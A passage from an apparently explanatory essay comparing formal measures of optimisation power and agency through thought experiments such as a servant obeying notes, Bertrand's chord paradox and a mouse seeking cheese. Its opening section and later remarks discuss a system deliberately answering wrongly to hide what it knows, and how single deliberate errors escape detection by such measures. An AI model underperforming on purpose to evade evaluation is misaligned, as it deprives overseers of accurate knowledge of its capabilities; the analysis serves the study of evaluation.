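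A system can also hide what it knows, for example by deliberately giving the wrong answer to a true-or-false question. It then scores zero on a test of accuracy, but its divergence from random guessing is 1 bit, the same as if it had answered correctly. The definition based on instrumental goals doesn't apply to a single answer.

On true-or-false questions, MEG gives the same score to a system that is always right and one that is always wrong, but only because there are two options. If each question has 1,000 possible answers, the system that is always right scores 9.97 bits, while the one that is always wrong scores 0.0014 bits, since a random guess is also wrong 99.9% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a policy gets the maximum score if it is the only best policy or the only worst one. With 1,000 options, many policies are equally bad, so the result doesn't apply to the system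 that is always wrong.

No measure can show from one wrong answer that it was deliberate. Someone guessing on 20 true-or-false questions would get them all wrong only about once in a million tries, so a system that did this would reveal that its errors were deliberate. If it answered only one question wrongly on purpose, the error would look like an ordinary mistake.

### A servant who obeys a note

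A servant in the example with eight worlds and eight buttons receives a note that names one of the eight end states. The servant always works out which button leads to that state and presses it. If the eight notes are equally likely, so are the eight end states, and the servant's pooled divergence from random pressing is 0 bits. But the note and the outcome share 3 bits of information, because an observer who reads the note knows exactly which state will follow.

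The table compares the servant with the jammed machine and the agent that always steers to state 3. All three face every combination of note and world equally often.

| | Average divergence for each note and world | Pooled divergence | Information shared by note and outcome | Information shared by world and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servant | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Jammed machine | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
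| Agent that steers to state 3 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The first column is the sum of the other three. The servant and the jammed machine rank equally on the pooled score, although the servant can do everything the steering agent can and will also change targets on request. An evaluator who knows about the note can measure the information in the third column, which is how the test with random targets works.

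MEG has a similar weakness. If the goal can only be about the end state, no ranking of the states predicts what the servant does, and the score is zero. MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction among the variables the goal can refer to. The goal can then be for the end state to match the note, and the servant scores 3 bits for that goal.

Sharing information with the note doesn't prove intelligence, though. A lift in an eight-storey building goes to whichever floor a passenger selects, wherever it starts from, so it also scores 3 bits. A disobedient servant who always brought about the state after the one on the note would score 3 bits too.

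### How the description of the states changes the score

All of these scores depend on how the evaluator describes the possible outcomes. A puzzle that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in the 1880s shows how much the description can matter. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line joining two points of the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle.

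Bertrand gave three answers, each based on treating the possibilities as equally likely. An agent that always drew a long chord would have a different amount of optimisation power under each answer.

| How to choose the chord | Probability of a long chord | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | 1/3 | 1.58 bits |
| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | 1/2 | 1 bit |
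| Pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint | 1/4 | 2 bits |

The choice can also change how agents rank. Suppose another agent achieves an outcome with a baseline probability of 0.3, which is worth 1.74 bits. It scores higher than the chord-drawing agent in the first two rows and lower in the third.

Symmetry doesn't settle the answer, which depends on the procedure for selecting the chord. The principle of indifference is the rule that possibilities are equally likely if there is no reason to favour any of them. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that every answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with this principle, because here it requires only that rotating the circle makes no difference. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that moving or resizing the circle should make no difference either, which gives an answer of 1/2. But *Failure and Uses of Jaynes'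 Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same symmetries.

This is a serious objection to any measure that treats all outcomes or all goals as equally likely, such as Yudkowsky's method of counting outcomes or a score for usefulness to a random goal. It matters less if the baseline is a physical process. For example, if straws fall on a circle from a great height, the process determines how often long chords occur, and renaming the chords doesn't change that frequency.

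Grouping outcomes still changes the score. If an evaluator records only whether the end state is odd or even, the agent that steers to state 3 has a pooled score of 1 bit instead of 3. Grouping can hide an effect but can't create one, because it never increases a divergence. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG also depends on whether a variable has two possible values or many.

### Testing across many environments

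Testing a system in many environments lowers the scores of the asteroid and the sneeze. It also makes the comparison between the rich person and the poor one fair, if each is tested in both positions. It does little to lower the molecule's score unless the evaluator includes many ponds where the molecule can't copy itself.

MacDermott and colleagues note that two policies that differ only in their first move can have very different MEG scores if that move leads them to spend their time in different parts of the world. Starting each policy from many places would reduce this difference, because the scores would depend less on a single lucky or unlucky move.

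Pooling brings back a weak requirement for a goal. The evaluator doesn't have to name the goal, but an agent gets credit only if it aims for similar outcomes everywhere. The servant and the astronomer get no credit, because the servant's target changes with the note and the astronomer's notes depend on the sky.

Testing across every possible goal as well would not solve this. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue in *Open Ended Intelligence* that a universal goal covering all others would be absurd, because any actions that achieved one part would work against another. The servant avoids this problem only because the note specifies one goal at a time.

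Weinbaum and Veitas also object that tests with fixed goals miss an important kind of intelligence, the ability to find the problem. Someone had to realise that supernovae were worth studying before anyone could ask an astronomer to observe them. This is a fair criticism of most intelligence tests. But Weinbaum and Veitas admit that their own concept of open-ended intelligence "can never be spoken of clearly", and they don't offer a way to score it.

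### Dividing by resources

Another way to correct for powerful machines and large fortunes is to divide an agent's effect by what it used. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarises Yudkowsky's October 2008 proposal to divide optimisation power either by the resources needed or by the amount of optimisation that went into the system earlier. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a reply to that proposal, quotes Ray Kurzweil's similar definition of intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals.

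Dividing by energy helps with the asteroid, which uses an enormous amount of energy to get its 26.6 bits. It doesn't help with the river machine, because the toddler and the engineer use the same amount of energy, so the toddler still gets 85% of the engineer's score. It makes the sneeze look much better, because the sneeze gets 10 bits from almost no energy. The person who leaves the machine alone and the empty chair use no energy, so calculating their scores against the random baseline would require dividing by zero.

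Dividing by wealth would overcorrect. If a poor person with $1,000 scores 3 bits and an equally capable rich person with $1 billion scores 10 bits, the poor person would look 300,000 times as intelligent. Dividing by what each of them spends on the same task works better. If both can get a well dug for $500, they get the same score however much money they have left. But the evaluator has to choose the task, so the measure depends on a goal again.

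Dividing by earlier optimisation lowers the score of a checkers program that looks up each move in a table, because someone had to work out all the entries. But the human brain is the product of billions of years of natural selection. If the evaluator counted all of that, people would score very badly, and there is no obvious point at which to start counting.

What counts as a resource can depend on the goal. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* includes the objection that something is a resource only if spending it means giving up something else of value. A tree is a resource to a carpenter, but it is part of the goal for an agent that wants to preserve forests. By the same reasoning, efficiency matters only for intermediate goals, because an agent that has achieved everything it wants has no use for the resources it saved.

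### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different consequences. A rock of the right size can block a pipe very effectively, but it would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

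A mouse in the middle of three squares illustrates the test. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse slides the wrong way a quarter of the time. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.7 and heading left with probability 0.3, so the mouse heads right. If the ice changes so that the mouse slides the wrong way three-quarters of the time, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that has learned about the change will then head left, while a toy that always rolls to the right will still head right.

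The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants. Kenton and colleagues vary one feature of the situation at a time and record which changes affect the mouse's policy. They then break the links between features. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. Getting the cheese leads to nothing further in this model, yet the mouse still responds to changes in where the cheese is likely to be, so getting the cheese is the goal.

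The test therefore reintroduces a goal, but the experimenter discovers it from the agent's behaviour. The paperclip maker would get credit for adapting its factories to a new kind of ore, regardless of what the evaluator would prefer it to make. A stone would get no credit, even if someone invented a goal to fit its behaviour, because it never adapts.

The test gives sensible answers in most of the hard cases:

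- The asteroid, the toddler and the lock fail, because they would do the same thing whatever it led to.
- The person who sneezes fails as far as the weather is concerned, since they would have sneezed anyway. The same person can still be an agent in other respects.
- The astronomer passes without affecting any stars. If clouds covered the patch with the supernova, pointing the telescope there would teach the astronomer nothing, and the astronomer would choose another patch.
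- The guard passes if a fire would make the guard carry the painting outside.
- The servant passes by pressing a different button when an engineer rewires the machine. The lift fails if it keeps running its motor as before after someone reverses the motor's direction.

An agent that holds back passes the test only if the experimenter finds a change that would make acting worthwhile. For example, the person at the river machine might press a button if one of the new courses would save the village. But someone who had sworn never to touch the machine would do nothing in every experiment, and the test could not show whether anyone was there. Similarly, a system that gives a wrong answer despite knowing the truth might give the right one if doing so led to something it wanted, but the experimenter would have to know what to offer.

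Some capable systems fail the test on their own but pass when considered together with the process that made them. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone turns the heater into a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to systems trained with rewards. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because it stops learning when training ends. A chess program could therefore fail the test and still beat every human player. The self-copying molecule is probably similar. One molecule can't adapt, but natural selection can change its descendants over many generations.

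The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the method identifies the mouse's position as the goal. If the model leaves out a decision, the method may identify one of that decision's effects as a decision. Abel and colleagues use this as evidence for frame-dependence, and add that whether something adapts is also relative. A rule for turning towards the cheese changes its output when the cheese moves, but the rule is fixed in that it always gives the same response to the same input.

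Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the correct decisions and goals if several assumptions hold. One is that agents respond optimally to every change, though real agents often don't. Another is that no two agents share a goal. In an example where a person and a robot do, the method treats them as a single agent. It would probably do the same with the servant and the writer of the note.

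The test also doesn't measure how intelligent an agent is, since a rat and a physicist can both pass. An evaluator could rank them by how many kinds of change each can handle, judging success by each agent's own goal. This would resemble the Legg-Hutter measure with the agent's goal in place of the reward, and it would have to correct for easy goals.

### The cases compared

The results in the table are inferences from the definitions, not published findings. The baseline is an idle machine for the river and random choice for the last two rows. "Can be low" means that the agent is capable but may not be seeking reward.

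| Case | Legg-Hutter measure | Divergence in one world | Pooled divergence | Empowerment | Convergent instrumental goals | Adapts to changed consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | Low | High | Low if it usually misses | None | Low | No |
| Self-copying molecule | Low | High | High where ingredients are common | None | High while ingredients last | No, but its descendants can |
| Toddler at the river machine | Low | High | High | High | Low | No |
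| Sneeze that changes the weather | Unaffected | High | None | High over the weather | Unaffected | No, as regards the weather |
| Rich person compared with an equally able poor one | Equal | Usually higher | Equal if they swap places | Higher | Higher unless they swap places | Both do |
| Astronomer | Can be low | None | None | None over the stars | Knowledge only | Yes |
| Guard | Can be low | Depends on the danger | Depends on the danger | Depends on the guard's options | Low | Yes |
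| Agent that holds back | Can be low | Almost none | Almost none | High | Low | Only if a change makes acting worthwhile |
| Deliberate wrong answer to a true-or-false question | Can be low | Same as for a right answer | Same as for a right answer | Same as for a right answer | Does not apply | Only if a right answer leads to something it wants |
| Servant with a note | Can be low | High | None | High | Depends on the notes | Yes |
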